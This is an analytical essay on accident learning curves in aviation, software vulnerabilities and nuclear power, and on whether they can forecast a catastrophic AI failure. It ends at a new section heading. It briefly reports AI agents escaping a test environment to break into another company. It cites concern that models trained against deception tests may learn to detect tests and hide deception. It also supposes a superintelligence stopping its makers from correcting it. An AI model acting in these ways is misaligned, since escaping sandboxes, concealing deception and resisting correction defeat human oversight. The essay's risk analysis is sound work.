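# Accident learning curves and the first catastrophic AI failure

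## Accident learning curves in aviation and software

An accident learning curve is the fall in a technology's accident rate as people gain experience with it. Steam boilers, railways and aircraft were all far more dangerous when they were new, and engineers used the early accidents to make later ones rarer. Commercial aviation is the standard example. Software's record is less encouraging, because programmers have repaired known flaws for decades and the number of newly reported flaws has still risen in every recent year.

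Optimists about artificial intelligence (AI) expect developers to learn from their mistakes as aircraft makers did, while pessimists expect flaws to keep appearing because AI systems are software. Both are reasoning about an AI failure that has not happened, one that damages a whole society and might leave nobody able to try again. The aviation and software records consist of frequent failures that society survived. It is not obvious that either record bears on such an event, and working that out requires some definitions.

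### Base rates and kinds of failure

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use it as the starting estimate for a new case, and the choice of reference class can matter more than any later refinement. Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his former student Jan Reig Torra sorted the world's countries into three groups by their air-safety records. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, the risk of death in 2018–22 was about 1 per 80 million boardings in each of the two safer groups, while the third group had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the first. The worldwide risk was 1 per 13.7 million boardings. The base rate for a passenger's next flight can therefore differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on the reference class.

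Exposure is the amount of use over which an analyst counts failures, such as flights, reactor-years or deployments. A count of accidents misleads when exposure changes. Hayes, the director of safety and insurance at the aviation data company Cirium, estimates that airlines carried about 5 billion passengers in 2024, up from 1.5 billion in 1990. Annual passenger deaths fell by some 80 per cent over roughly the same time, so a passenger's chance of dying in an air crash is about one-seventeenth of what it was. Barnett prefers boardings to miles or flight hours as the unit of exposure because travellers want to know their chance of dying when they board a flight, which deaths per boarding measure.

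An ordinary harm is a failure that does limited damage and leaves the people responsible able to investigate and repair it. AI has already caused some. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant them to stay inside an isolated test environment. The break-in took hours, where a human would probably have needed weeks (Carrier Management, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Both companies survived and could investigate.

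A catastrophic failure does damage on the scale of a society or larger, whether or not recovery is possible. The 1918 influenza pandemic was catastrophic in this sense because it killed tens of millions of people, even though the societies it struck recovered. Aviation bodies use the word more loosely, for a single crash with many deaths. Such a crash is terrible, but it is an ordinary harm under this definition.

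A failure is irrecoverable if those who would have learned from it cannot try again. Human extinction after a large asteroid impact is the clearest example. Whether a failure is irrecoverable depends on who the learners are. A lone climber killed when a rope breaks cannot try again, but other climbers can learn from the accident and buy better rope.

A first-of-kind failure is one that no earlier failure resembles in cause and setting. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first model of jet airliner in service, broke up over the Mediterranean because metal fatigue had cracked their pressurised cabins. No jet airliner had failed in that way before, so these losses were first-of-kind. They were also ordinary in the sense above. Investigators recovered wreckage and reproduced the cracking in a water tank, and designers changed how they built cabins.

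### The learning-curve formula

Engineers who study reliability commonly write a learning curve as a power law, a form many of them know as the Duane model. Let T be the exposure accumulated so far and N(T) the number of failures to expect by then. The formula is

N(T) = aT^b

where a is the number of failures expected in the first unit of exposure and b sets the shape of the curve. The failure rate at any point is the derivative of N with respect to T:

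rate = abT^(b−1)

When b equals 1, the exponent b−1 is zero and the rate stays constant at a. When b is below 1, the rate falls as exposure grows, which is what people mean by learning. When b is above 1, the rate rises.

Suppose a new type of aircraft has a = 10 and b = 0.5, with exposure in units of 100,000 flights. Then N(T) = 10√T, and the rate is 5/√T.

| Exposure so far (units of 100,000 flights) | Failures expected so far | Failure rate per unit |
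|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

The failure rate falls tenfold between the first row and the last, but total failures rise from 10 to 100. Learning makes failures less frequent but never impossible. Each doubling of exposure multiplies the rate by 2^(b−1), about 0.71 here, so the gains slow over time, and the operators must quadruple their total experience each time they halve the rate. With b = 1.2, each doubling would instead raise the rate by about 15 per cent.

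Every failure adds one to N, so a scraped wingtip counts as much as a crash with no survivors unless the analyst counts them separately. The analyst can draw a separate curve for crashes only if the data include enough of them.

### The aviation series

Barnett and Reig Torra's series, published in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), covers commercial passenger flights worldwide. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* lists the value for each period. The last column in the table below is the ratio of each value to the one above it.

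| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Over the whole period the risk fell by a factor of 39, halving about every nine years on average. Barnett puts the decline at about 7 per cent a year. The decline was uneven, and the last row covers only five years, several of which had few flights because of the pandemic. The count includes deliberate attacks on aviation as well as accidents. It excludes deaths linked to the spread of Covid-19 on aircraft, which the two researchers estimated separately at around 4,760 worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. Many of those deaths were among people who had not flown but caught the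 virus from someone infected in flight.

Figures for later years mostly continue the trend, with some noise. Hayes, whose measure is close to Barnett's, reports one passenger death per 1.8 million passengers carried in the 1990s, per 3.5 million in 2000–09, per 12.9 million in 2010–19 and per 27 million in 2020–24. His latest death rate is about half Barnett's for 2018–22, and the difference in years probably accounts for much of the gap. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts fatal accidents per flight instead of deaths per passenger, and reports an improvement from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25. This improvement is slower, and at that pace the rate would take about thirteen years to halve.

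Single years are nearly useless for judging the trend. ICAO (2025), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 72 deaths on scheduled commercial flights in 2023 and 296 in 2024. In July 2026, ICAO reported that the toll rose to 387 in 2025, even though fatal accidents fell from ten to four. The 2025 toll amounts to 78 deaths per billion passengers, or one per 12.8 million, slightly worse than Barnett's average for 2018–22. It was high because of two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, which account for over 77 per cent of the 394 onboard deaths in IATA's count for that year. The definition of an accident also shifts a little. IATA includes an event without deaths only if the structural damage costs more than $1 million or a tenth of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, and it has not raised those thresholds for inflation since 2005. Some damage that would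 once have cost too little to count now qualifies, which hides some of the improvement.

A halving per decade is a trend over calendar time, whereas the power law describes a trend over experience, and in aviation the two differ. The total number of past failures cannot shrink, so b cannot be negative. Under the power law, the rate therefore cannot fall by a larger factor than exposure has grown. Multiplying Hayes's deaths per year by his passengers per death gives roughly 1.8 billion passengers a year in the 1990s, 2.4 billion in the 2000s, 3.9 billion in the 2010s and 3.7 billion in 2020–24. If experience is counted only from 1990, an assumption that favors the formula, cumulative exposure grew about tenfold between the mid-1990s and 2022, while the death rate fell fifteenfold. No power law in passengers carried can produce so large a fall, so part of the improvement must have come from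 changes over time that did not depend on the number of passengers carried.

If we apply the aviation trend to a technology whose use grows much faster than air travel, the forecasts "twice as safe every decade" and "safer with every doubling of use" quickly diverge.

### The software series

Software has no equivalent of deaths per boarding, but it does have a public catalogue of reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns each one a number, and anyone can count the entries. The annual totals below are sums of the monthly figures in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

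| Year | Vulnerabilities published | Change on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,600 | – |
| 2023 | 28,300 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,700 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,800 | +20% |
| 2026, to 21 November | 100,900 | more than doubled |

October 2026 brought 17,004 CVE entries, more than the first four months of 2025 combined. Other counts differ by a few per cent. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites totals for the year of 100,222 on 13 November from the security firm VulnCheck and 97,664 a day later from the website CVE.ICU. Both totals, like Epoch AI's, were already more than twice the 2025 total with weeks of the year left.

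Loss figures usually come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to it for 2025, in 1,008,597 complaints, up from 859,532 the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The losses were 26 per cent higher than in 2024 (AARP, 2026). A decade earlier, the centre received 288,000 complaints, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*.

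Losses and vulnerabilities both rose, but most of the money was lost to fraud, which depends more on deceiving people than on flaws in software. Cyber-enabled fraud makes up $17.7 billion of the 2025 total. Ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's computers and demand payment, is much more closely connected to software flaws, and its reported losses were $32.3 million, under 0.2 per cent of the total. That figure is too low, since Security Point Break (2026) relays the FBI's caution that many victims leave out downtime, lost business and the cost of repairs. The loss series is therefore a poor measure of the harm that software flaws cause, but no better measure has the same coverage.

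The count of vulnerabilities does not fill the gap either, because a vulnerability does harm only when someone exploits it, and attackers exploit few of them. Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit 0.23 per cent of the flaws published in the first eight months of 2026 (Help Net Security, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026). Microsoft estimates that attackers have exploited about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 disclosed since 1999 (Cybernews, *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*).

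The CVE count also rises when people search harder for flaws or record more of them. Epoch AI warns users of its data that the developers of the Linux operating system gained the right to issue CVE numbers in February 2024 and began numbering thousands of routine bug fixes. GitHub, the code-hosting site, published 785 entries in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) attributes this increase to a larger staff and a campaign to number old advisories. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (jericho, 2026) compares the 48,175 entries of 2025 with the 44,146 flaws in VulnDB, a commercial database that covers every CVE entry and many other flaws, and concludes that at least 4,000 of the entries were not distinct vulnerabilities. The count also misses some flaws, since large cloud providers often fix flaws in their own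 systems without requesting a number.

Much of the jump in 2026 probably reflects searching with AI tools. A VulnCheck researcher whom Cornelißen quotes attributes most of the increase to these tools, though no one has a reliable count. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, argues that many open-source projects are only now receiving sustained scrutiny. A rising count can be good news, because flaws can be fixed once someone finds them. Google shipped 3,686 security fixes in its Chrome browser between January and October 2026, against 270 in all of 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). That increase does not mean Chrome became nearly fourteen times as dangerous. The closest equivalent in aviation is the number of cracks that inspectors find in aircraft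 on the ground, which rises when the airline hires more inspectors.

Exploited flaws are closer to actual harm than published ones, and their number has grown, but far less than the number of published flaws. Google's researchers recorded 127 exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from under 11 a month to nearly 18. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed 245 in 2025 and, by NDTV's count in November, 283 in 2026. A fall in the ratio of exploited to published flaws doesn't show that risk is falling, because the ratio drops whenever cataloguers file more entries. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock keeps the two counts separate for this reason. Neither count comes with a measure of exposure, such as devices in use or hours of operation, so neither gives a rate in the sense of the formula.

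### From either record to catastrophic AI risk

To move from aviation or software to the probability of a catastrophic AI failure, a forecaster has to accept four premises:

1. Failures recur often enough for someone to measure a rate.
2. People survive each failure and can repair what caused it.
3. The repair carries over to the next system.
4. Minor and major failures share causes, so that a trend in one holds for the other.

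Premise 1 is a matter of arithmetic. Under the power law, the usual estimate of b from n recorded failures has a margin of error of about 1/√n of its value, which is 10 per cent after a hundred failures and 50 per cent after four. With no failures, b can't be estimated. Aviation has the same problem with fatal accidents. In *Airlines as Baseball Players*, Barnett supposes that fatal accidents in the United States happen at random, at an average of one a year. A year then has a 37 per cent chance of no fatal accidents, 37 per cent of one, 18 per cent of two and 8 per cent of three or more, so the yearly count varies even if safety hasn't changed.

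Using T in the formula depends on Premise 2, because exposure accumulates only if people keep flying or writing software after each failure. The formula does not account for a failure that ends the series. An AI failure could end it at the first critical try, meaning the first occasion on which such a failure would be irrecoverable.

A single learning curve can span generations of a technology only if Premise 3 holds. The Comet investigation made other makers' jets safer because those jets also had pressurised metal cabins. If each new airliner had failed for its own reasons, the industry would have had many short curves, each starting from a high accident rate, instead of one long one. The premise also depends on organisations learning from their failures, which requires conditions that not every industry meets.

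Under premise 4, a forecaster can estimate rare failures from common ones. Barnett's own remedy for sparse data depends on this premise. He and three MIT undergraduates took about 5,000 incidents and accidents in US aviation between 1994 and 2008 and assigned each one the average share of passengers killed in very similar events. If 2 per cent of the worst runway near-collisions end in a crash that kills half the passengers on one airliner, each such near-collision counts as one-hundredth of a total loss, even if nobody died. For 2007, when nobody died on a scheduled US flight, the adjusted risk was 1 in 14.8 million per flight. For 1999, the recorded risk was 1 in 129 million and the adjusted risk was 1 in 5.8 million, which would make 1999 a very lucky year.

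Barnett acknowledges a weakness in this method. Scheduled US aircraft had 65 critical near-collisions between 1994 and 2008 but no mid-air collisions. He thinks it absurd to put the risk at zero, but says that any low positive number "raises very serious issues", because the data contain no collisions to show how often a near-collision becomes one. Anyone estimating the probability of catastrophe from AI incidents has the same problem, without even a substitute like the 37 collisions between private aircraft that Barnett could consult. Safety researchers have long disputed whether minor accidents predict fatal ones, even in established industries.

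An optimist who cites aviation openly relies on all four premises. The falling accident rate was measured, the industry survived the accidents, and repairs spread from one aircraft type to the next. The optimist also expects the chance of an AI disaster to fall as everyday AI failures decline.

The pessimist's argument needs all its premises, although it may seem to need fewer. The software count consists of flaws that people found, published and in most cases fixed, without a catastrophe. To predict a catastrophe from that count, the pessimist must assume that AI failures will also be numerous and that disastrous failures have the same causes as trivial ones, so that a steady supply of small flaws implies a steady chance of a very large one. The need for premises 2 and 3 is less obvious. The software count records the flaws that still appear even though programmers patch old ones and apply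 what they learn to the next product. If nobody could repair AI failures, or if repairs did not carry over, AI would lack the process that produced the software count, so the count could not supply a base rate for AI. That world might well be more dangerous than the one the pessimist describes, but the argument for expecting it depends on the absence of repair, and the number of published vulnerabilities does not support that argument.

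## What institutions need in order to learn from a failure

Airlines and programmers have had thousands of failures to learn from. Rocket builders and nuclear operators have had far fewer, and the serious ones have been very expensive, but society survived all of them and the engineers went back to work. Rocketry and nuclear power are therefore a good test of two of the forecaster's premises, that failures recur often enough to measure a rate and that a repair carries over to the next system.

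A repair reaches the next system only if somebody notices the failure, reports it to people who can act, and finds its cause. Engineers then have to repair that cause, and the repair has to fit the next design. If each of these five steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five succeed 59 per cent of the time. If one of them succeeds only half the time, all five succeed about one time in three. The steps are probably not independent, because an organisation that hides its failures is unlikely to explain them well, but one weak step is still enough to stop most failures from leading to a repair in the next system.

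### Where the steps break

Reliability engineers call a failure evident if operators discover it in the normal course of work, and hidden if they do not. A driver notices a flat tyre within seconds but may not notice a flat spare until she needs it. Emergency equipment is especially prone to hidden failure because nobody uses it on ordinary days. The tyre example comes from *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay that a former ExxonMobil risk assessor wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI.

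The essay warns that AI training could hide failures that would otherwise be evident. Developers test a model for deception by putting it in a staged situation where it would benefit from deceiving them. If they then train the model to pass such tests, it may become more honest, or it may become better at recognising tests and concealing what it does. Developers would detect fewer deceptions in either case, so they couldn't tell from the test results which had happened.

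Operators can also see an event without understanding what it means. *Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures*, from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that investigators of a major accident sometimes find earlier events or trends that pointed to it but that nobody recognised at the time. An analyst fitting a learning curve would count the years before the accident as experience, although the operators had not yet learned from those warnings.

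The nuclear industry appears strongest at reporting. An international system collects reports of events at nuclear plants for operators elsewhere to use, as described in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020). Outsiders see much less. Governments must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about any event at level 2 or above on the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale, but the agency keeps those notices public for only 12 months, according to *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018). French operators report about 12,000 events a year and class 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, but almost none appear in the scale's database, according to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016).

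Uneven reporting can badly distort an accident rate. Rose and Sweeting compared the number of publicly known accidents in each country with its reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Outside the United States, known accidents rose with reactor-years. The United States had 54 known accidents, when the rate elsewhere implied about 15. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or Americans recorded more of the accidents they had. Comparisons between decades have the same ambiguity.

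Finding a cause takes evidence and a lot of work. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven crew, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. Nuclear operators and regulators rely on similar root-cause investigations. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, traces the results of those investigations over fifty years. Investigators in both fields start with a detailed understanding of how the machine should work. According to a MIRI essay, safety engineers usually have detailed causal models and years or decades of data, whereas AI developers have benchmarks.

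Some safety fixes from nuclear accidents have spread to other reactors. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) describes several. A fire at Windscale in Britain in 1957 led designers to put multiple barriers between the fuel and the outside world. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. An accident at EBR-I, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, led to the rule that a rise in a reactor's power must itself tend to slow the reaction. However, the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 didn't follow that rule at low power, even though the rule was decades old by then.

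### Learning from launches

Orbital rockets suit this kind of study because launch failures are hard to hide, as the University of Colorado Denver noted in *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Reporting gaps therefore distort the data less than they do in nuclear power.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004. Researchers already knew that organisations tend to perform better as they gain experience, but not whether successes or failures were responsible. Madsen and Desai estimated separately how each was related to later performance. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and the chance that a future launch would succeed rose with the number of past failures. Knowledge from failure also faded more slowly than knowledge from success. How much an organisation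 learned depended on the size of the failure and on the experience it already had.

This is good evidence that repairs can carry over from one launch to the next, but it fits awkwardly with the learning-curve formula, which counts every unit of exposure equally. If organisations learn more from failures than from successes, a safe industry has less to learn from, and its improvement should slow for that reason alone. Knowledge can also fade. To illustrate with rates that do not come from the study, an organisation that lost 10 per cent of its knowledge each year would lose half in under seven years, and one that lost 20 per cent a year would lose half in just over three. The formula cannot represent this loss because exposure in it only accumulates.

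The launch data also over-represent organisations that could afford to try again after a run of failures, because those that gave up have no later launches to measure. According to Morgan's *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Madsen recommends learning from smaller and cheaper mistakes. That is sensible advice for a rocket company if its small mistakes share causes with its large ones.

### The nuclear accident record

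Nuclear power allows a harder test because a few of its accidents have been enormous. For their 2015 analysis, Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 accidents from public documents and news reports. They estimated the cost of each in 2013 dollars, including property damage, clean-up, evacuation and $6 million for every death. The 2016 summary extends the list to 216 events. Its statistics are based mainly on the 104 that cost at least $20 million, because smaller events often go unreported.

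These costly events became much less frequent from the 1970s, dropped again after Chernobyl, and have since stayed roughly flat at about 0.003 per reactor per year. With 388 reactors in operation, that is slightly more than one event a year worldwide. So far this looks like an accident learning curve that has levelled off.

The costs changed in a less reassuring way. The median event cost $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards, but the largest losses became much more extreme. From 1980 onwards, a Pareto distribution describes the costs well:

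P(cost > x) = (20/x)^0.55

where x is the cost in millions of dollars and is at least 20. About one event in nine then costs more than $1 billion, and about one in 108 costs more than $100 billion. Making an event ten times as costly makes it only about 3.5 times rarer, so most of the expected damage comes from the rarest events. With no ceiling on the cost of an accident, the average cost under this formula is infinite. Even if no accident could ever cost more than the one at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Wheatley and colleagues put the average yearly loss at about $1.5 billion, with a standard deviation of $8 billion.

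They suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island prevented many moderate accidents without removing the possibility of extreme ones. They also think it plausible that the industry began reporting more small events after 1979, which would lower the median without making any reactor safer. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, though changes in reporting can hardly explain Chernobyl or Fukushima.

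The largest accidents may follow a separate pattern. On a logarithmic scale of radiation released, where each unit is a tenfold increase, most events lie below 5, while four lie between 7 and 8. Wheatley and colleagues call such outliers "dragon-kings", extremes that do not belong to the same distribution as smaller events, perhaps because an accident becomes uncontrollable past a certain point. If they are right, a forecaster cannot extrapolate from the smaller releases to the largest. Their test gives a p-value of 0.04, so a result at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in 25 if no separate group existed. A different test gave weaker evidence for costs, with p-values of around 0.1.

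Rose and Sweeting counted four core melts, accidents in which the reactor's fuel melts, in power reactors up to the end of 2011. They treated the three at Fukushima as one because the same earthquake and tsunami caused them. Four melts in 14,766 reactor-years is a rate of one per 3,700 reactor-years. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548, a ninefold range. American regulators' 1975 safety study had predicted one per 20,000.

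Four melts are too few to show a trend, so Rose and Sweeting added lesser accidents from two lists. They found no evidence of learning in the 16 accidents on a list published by *The Guardian*. On a longer list by Sovacool, the rate fell from 0.010 accidents per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, while cumulative experience grew from 96 to 14,704 reactor-years. If we fit the power law to those two endpoints, b is about 0.82, and each doubling of experience cuts the accident rate by about 12 per cent. This shows slow learning, but the result depends on which list the analyst uses.

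| Finding about nuclear accidents | Events behind it |
|---|---|
| Events costing $20 million or more became rarer, then levelled off | 104 |
| The median cost fell after 1979 | 44 before 1980, 59 afterwards |
| The largest radiation releases form a separate group | 15, of which 4 are in the group |
| Core melts occur about once in 3,700 reactor-years | 4 |
| Two accidents account for 84 per cent of all costs | 2 |

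With so few events, revising one estimate can substantially change each accident's share of the total damage. The 2015 analysis implies that Chernobyl cost about $30 billion, and attributes nearly 60 per cent of all damage to Fukushima. *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) lists the team's figures from the following year as $259 billion for Chernobyl and $166 billion for Fukushima. The higher Chernobyl figure reduced Fukushima's share of the total to about a third, though its own estimated cost had not changed.

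Among the worst accidents, chance could easily hide learning or be mistaken for it. Suppose the true rate of core melts stays at one per 3,700 reactor-years. Over the next 14,766 reactor-years, about 33 years for a fleet of 443 reactors, we should expect four more. But there is a 24 per cent chance of two or fewer, in which case observers would probably conclude that the rate had halved.

Later work by some of the same researchers gives a more favourable account. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, used events in which core damage did not occur but would have if something else had also failed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to study such precursors since 1979, as Sattison (2004) recounts in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*. Analysts estimate the probability that each event would have ended in core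 damage, add up these probabilities, and divide by the reactor-years of operation:

core damage frequency ≈ (sum of the probabilities) / (reactor-years)

If 1,000 reactor-years produced fifty precursors, each with a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a core melt, the estimated rate would be one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. By this measure, the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below one per 10,000 reactor-years.

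This result is compatible with the heavy tail of costs because it concerns the frequency of core damage in American reactors, while the cost studies cover the size of losses worldwide. It is the better evidence that American operators learned. But Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare accidents beyond what designers planned for. Their estimate for Japan, South Korea and India combined is 1.4 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years without the Fukushima events and about 13.5 with them, so someone who had learned only from the other events would have underestimated the rate by a factor of nearly ten.

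In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) again found a Pareto distribution and a separate group of extremes, this time in the severity of precursors. They attribute 95 per cent of the risk to factors that originate outside the plant's own systems, so years of smooth operation are a poor guide to how a plant would fare in a tsunami.

### Single events and near misses

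*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can learn when they have had very few accidents. They can learn more from a single accident by examining more aspects of it and bringing in observers with different interests, much as the Columbia investigators did. They can also study near misses or construct hypothetical accidents.

Nuclear engineers have taken the hypothetical approach very far. The safety analysis for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland models more than 200 events that could start an accident and millions of sequences that might follow, and its documentation runs to over 10,000 pages. Such analyses are still incomplete. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the regulator's models had not captured 30 per cent of the significant precursors that occurred in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

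An organisation also needs its members to agree on what an event meant, and they may agree on the wrong interpretation. March and colleagues warn that the methods they describe do not guarantee agreement, valid knowledge or even the organisation's survival. A near miss, an event that could have become a serious accident but did not, is especially easy to misread. Managers can take it as a sign of how close they came to disaster or as proof that their safeguards work.

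The 2011 tsunami flooded two neighbouring nuclear sites. At Fukushima Daiichi, three reactors melted down. At Fukushima Daini, one of four external power lines survived, and the operators kept control. Wheatley and colleagues call the operators' handling of the emergency outstanding, but a review of Daini leads to better power supplies only if it asks what would have happened without that last line.

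Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but some participants read that the mission succeeded, others that luck saved the craft after a flaw emerged, and others that the craft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one who lost the craft.

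A team may have to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather after earlier drives in such weather ended without damage. Surviving a hazard can sometimes be good evidence that it is less dangerous than people feared, but if the team already knows the probability of damage, the earlier escapes should not change it. The team might accept that probability and still take the risk more readily because nothing went wrong before. It would then have noticed the near misses, reported them accurately and still drawn the wrong lesson.

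The American precursor programme is a partial remedy. Its analysts must quantify how close each event came to core damage, so they record a lucky escape as a fraction of an accident, whereas a manager might have recorded it as a success.

### When a learning curve covers the worst failures

People can use a field's learning curve to forecast its worst failures only if the field has already had several of them in comparable systems. Rose and Sweeting, working from four core melts, could estimate the rate only to within a ninefold range and found no usable trend. People must also have recorded failures about equally thoroughly over time, or a change in the count may reflect a change in reporting. The distribution of severity must hold steady too, which it did not in nuclear power, where accidents became less frequent while the largest losses grew. Investigators must be able to find the causes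 of failures, and the repairs must apply to later systems.

Rapid design change undermines several of these conditions at once. At one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, a design with 50 reactors would have to run for 74 years before its operators should expect one. Precursors help only if analysts can pool them. Wheatley and colleagues justify pooling by pointing out that most existing reactors belong to one generation, with a limited number of designs and manufacturers. The 2016 cost study leaves out the newest reactor designs because they lack operating experience.

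We can put rough numbers on the loss. Suppose each design accumulates an exposure of G before a new one replaces it, and a fraction k of all earlier experience remains useful. After many designs, the useful experience at the end of each one approaches

G / (1 − k)

and can't grow any further. Take the imaginary aircraft from the formula's earlier example, whose failure rate was 5/√T. The table gives the rate that it would approach, per unit of exposure.

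| Exposure per design (G) | Nothing carries over | Half carries over | Nine-tenths carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 units | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 5 units | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.71 |

With a single stable design, the rate would keep falling for as long as people used it. If designs are replaced regularly, the rate stops falling at the value in the table, however long the industry continues. Replacing designs five times as often more than doubles the final rate, unless a larger share of experience carries over. AI developers often replace a model within months, which puts them in the lower row or below it.

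Institutions can keep their habits of noticing and reporting failures through frequent redesigns, and a general principle such as using multiple barriers can outlast many designs. The most important number is therefore the share of experience that carries over from one design to the next, which a forecaster can estimate only by comparing failures across successive designs. There may be enough data to do this for ordinary failures, but the worst failures are too rare, so the forecaster has to assume that lessons about them carry over at the same rate as lessons about ordinary ones.

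## Failures that allow no second attempt

Rocket builders and nuclear operators could learn from their worst accidents because they survived them. Premise 2 of the forecaster's argument assumes that people will also survive each AI failure and be able to repair its cause. Much of the disagreement about catastrophic AI risk is about this premise, but people confuse the issue by using "catastrophic", "irrecoverable" and "unprecedented" as if they meant the same thing.

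### Which failures end the learning

A failure can be catastrophic, irrecoverable or first-of-kind without being either of the others. The 1918 influenza pandemic was catastrophic but neither irrecoverable nor first-of-kind, since influenza pandemics had struck in earlier centuries. The death of the last known thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, in a Tasmanian zoo in 1936 was irrecoverable because no zoo could try again with thylacines. But it damaged no society, and thylacines had been dying in captivity for decades. The Comet break-ups were first-of-kind but neither catastrophic nor irrecoverable.

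Premise 2 is false only if people cannot recover from a failure. A first-of-kind failure casts doubt on premise 3, because repairs to older systems may not fit the new one. A catastrophe that people recover from does terrible harm but contradicts neither premise.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that humanity gets one try at building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A commenter replied by asking whether any extinction threat allows more than one try. The commenter gave three examples of such threats: a giant asteroid, very prolonged global warming, and highly intelligent, genetically engineered people who turn out to be psychopaths. Extinction is irreversible in all three, he pointed out, so calling a threat "one-shot" seems to add nothing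 to calling it an extinction threat.

The term "critical" is most useful when applied to an attempt rather than a threat. A try is critical if making it is likely to prevent further tries. If an asteroid is ten years away and a mission to deflect it misses, there may be time to launch another, so the first mission is not necessarily critical. If the defenders instead rely on a shield close to the Earth, they will learn whether it works only when the asteroid arrives, too late to build a better one. Relying on the shield is therefore a critical try, although the threat is the same.

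Warming also looks more like a deadline, since governments can try one policy, watch the results and try another. A large geoengineering project with permanent side effects might still be a critical try. Yudkowsky thought that warming would hardly kill literally everyone, but noted that it is difficult to reverse. With engineered people, it depends on scale. One dangerous individual is probably a recoverable mistake, but a whole generation would vote, hold office and influence how the next generation was engineered, perhaps to resemble itself, so an early error could become permanent.

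Launching a superintelligence is a critical try if the system could stop its makers from launching a corrected version, for instance by killing them.

Novelty comes in degrees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, illustrated this in his reply with two space launches. Putting a rocket into orbit when nothing has left the atmosphere before is almost entirely new. Sending astronauts to a space station in a capsule identical to ten that have made the trip safely is hardly new, because only the passengers differ. That flight is still critical for the people aboard, but the ten earlier ones are excellent evidence about how it will go. The first critical try in AI is worrying to the extent that it is both critical and new.

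### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky's case rests on three historical examples, chosen to show that learning from earlier cases helps and can still fall short.

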